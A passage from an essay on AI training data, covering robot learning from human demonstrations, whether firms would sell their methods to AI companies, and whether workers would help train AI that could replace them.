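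Another difficulty is that Forethought's 1,000 cameras would record only people. In *DexRoam* (2026), a robot trained only on human demonstrations, 50 per task, never succeeded. After the researchers added 25 robot demonstrations, it did at least as well as one trained on 50 robot demonstrations alone. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) got better results from human data alone, with an average score of 38% with 25 demonstrations per task and 52% with 200. Recordings of people are useful, but each kind of robot may need some practice with its own body, at least until the methods improve.

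Faster learning should make it much easier to pass on local knowledge. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) points out that an instruction to put away the groceries doesn't include where a family keeps the milk or that they like the jars pushed to one side of the fridge. One demonstration could show both. The family would still have to give the demonstration, and the robot would have to remember it for longer than 30 seconds.

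### Would firms hand over the data?

Forethought is more worried about firms refusing to have their methods recorded than about the time recording takes. A firm's unusual methods may be its main advantage over competitors, and if it lets an AI company learn them, those competitors can soon buy the same skill. AI companies therefore often win business customers today by promising never to train on their data.

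Forethought first replies that AI companies could pay a very high price. A model trained on one firm's methods could be worth more to the whole economy than the firm could earn from those methods itself, so both sides could gain. The AI company could also pay in its own shares. But some chief executives may want to keep running their businesses, and others may hold out for a higher price.

A footnote in Forethought's newsletter gives an example of why holding out can make sense. Three firms supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. An AI company needs data from all three to get the full benefit.

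| Firms that sell | Industry profit | Each seller gets | A firm that refuses gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
| Two | $5 | $0.50 at most | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3, if they split it equally | – |

If two firms sell, they end up poorer, because the third now has the only scarce ingredient. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have done better by refusing. The firms could avoid this by agreeing to sell together, and an AI company could make each offer depend on the others accepting. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is. The example probably fits poorly where hundreds of firms know much the same things, since an AI company could ask another one.

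The second reply, which Forethought finds more convincing, is an exclusive deal. The AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns more slowly because it can't draw on everyone's experience. A workshop with 20 machinists would produce

20 × 4/12 ≈ 6.7 person-years

in four months. A fault that each machinist meets once in ten years would have only about an even chance of appearing at all. For local facts, however, exclusivity costs almost nothing, because other workshops' recordings wouldn't contain them anyway.

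Even an exclusive deal could fail if the firm doesn't trust the AI company to honour it. Laws on customer data may also cause delays, although Forethought notes that firms already store sensitive data with cloud providers.

Its last reply is that once one firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition will make it hard for the others to keep refusing. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the rapid progress in data centres. This argument is much less persuasive for public services or firms with few competitors, which can refuse for longer. Reed thinks organisations with valuable data have far more power than they realise and should use that power.

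### Would workers teach their replacements?

A firm can sell only the knowledge it can get from its staff. In the early twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. He wanted to write down the "rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" that workers had picked up from each other and from experience. Sarah O'Connor's column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) compares this with AI training.

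One of her examples is the investment firm Bridgewater, which wanted AI to find the news and financial documents that mattered to its investment decisions. General-purpose models were right only about half the time, and better written instructions didn't help. Bridgewater's experts then helped train a smaller model, which reached about 85%. Ford similarly rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality checks.

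O'Connor argues that this kind of training needs workers' consent and active help, so employers can't just repeat what Taylor did. Workers might agree if they expected better tools, more interesting jobs or higher pay. They might refuse if they expected the AI to replace them or feared losing control over their work. Taylor's managers used what they had learned to dictate how workers did each task and how long they took, and strikes followed.

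The garment workers filmed in Karur are a counterexample, since companies recorded them without explaining much to them. Consent probably matters less for recording visible movements than for recording judgement. But a worker who distrusts the camera can follow the manual exactly while it is running, much as one Xerox technician hid his tips from inspectors.

O'Connor expects workers with hard-won tacit knowledge to have more bargaining power than they realise. That seems right for people whose knowledge is rare, but it is less clear for common skills. Forethought's plan needs only 1,000 volunteers per job, and a trade with 200,000 members would probably supply them even if most refused. A union could change this by bargaining for the whole trade, and O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use their members' position. The foreman who alone knows about the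 gate has some leverage without a union, although he may not have much if a robot can learn the same thing by watching the gate for a year.
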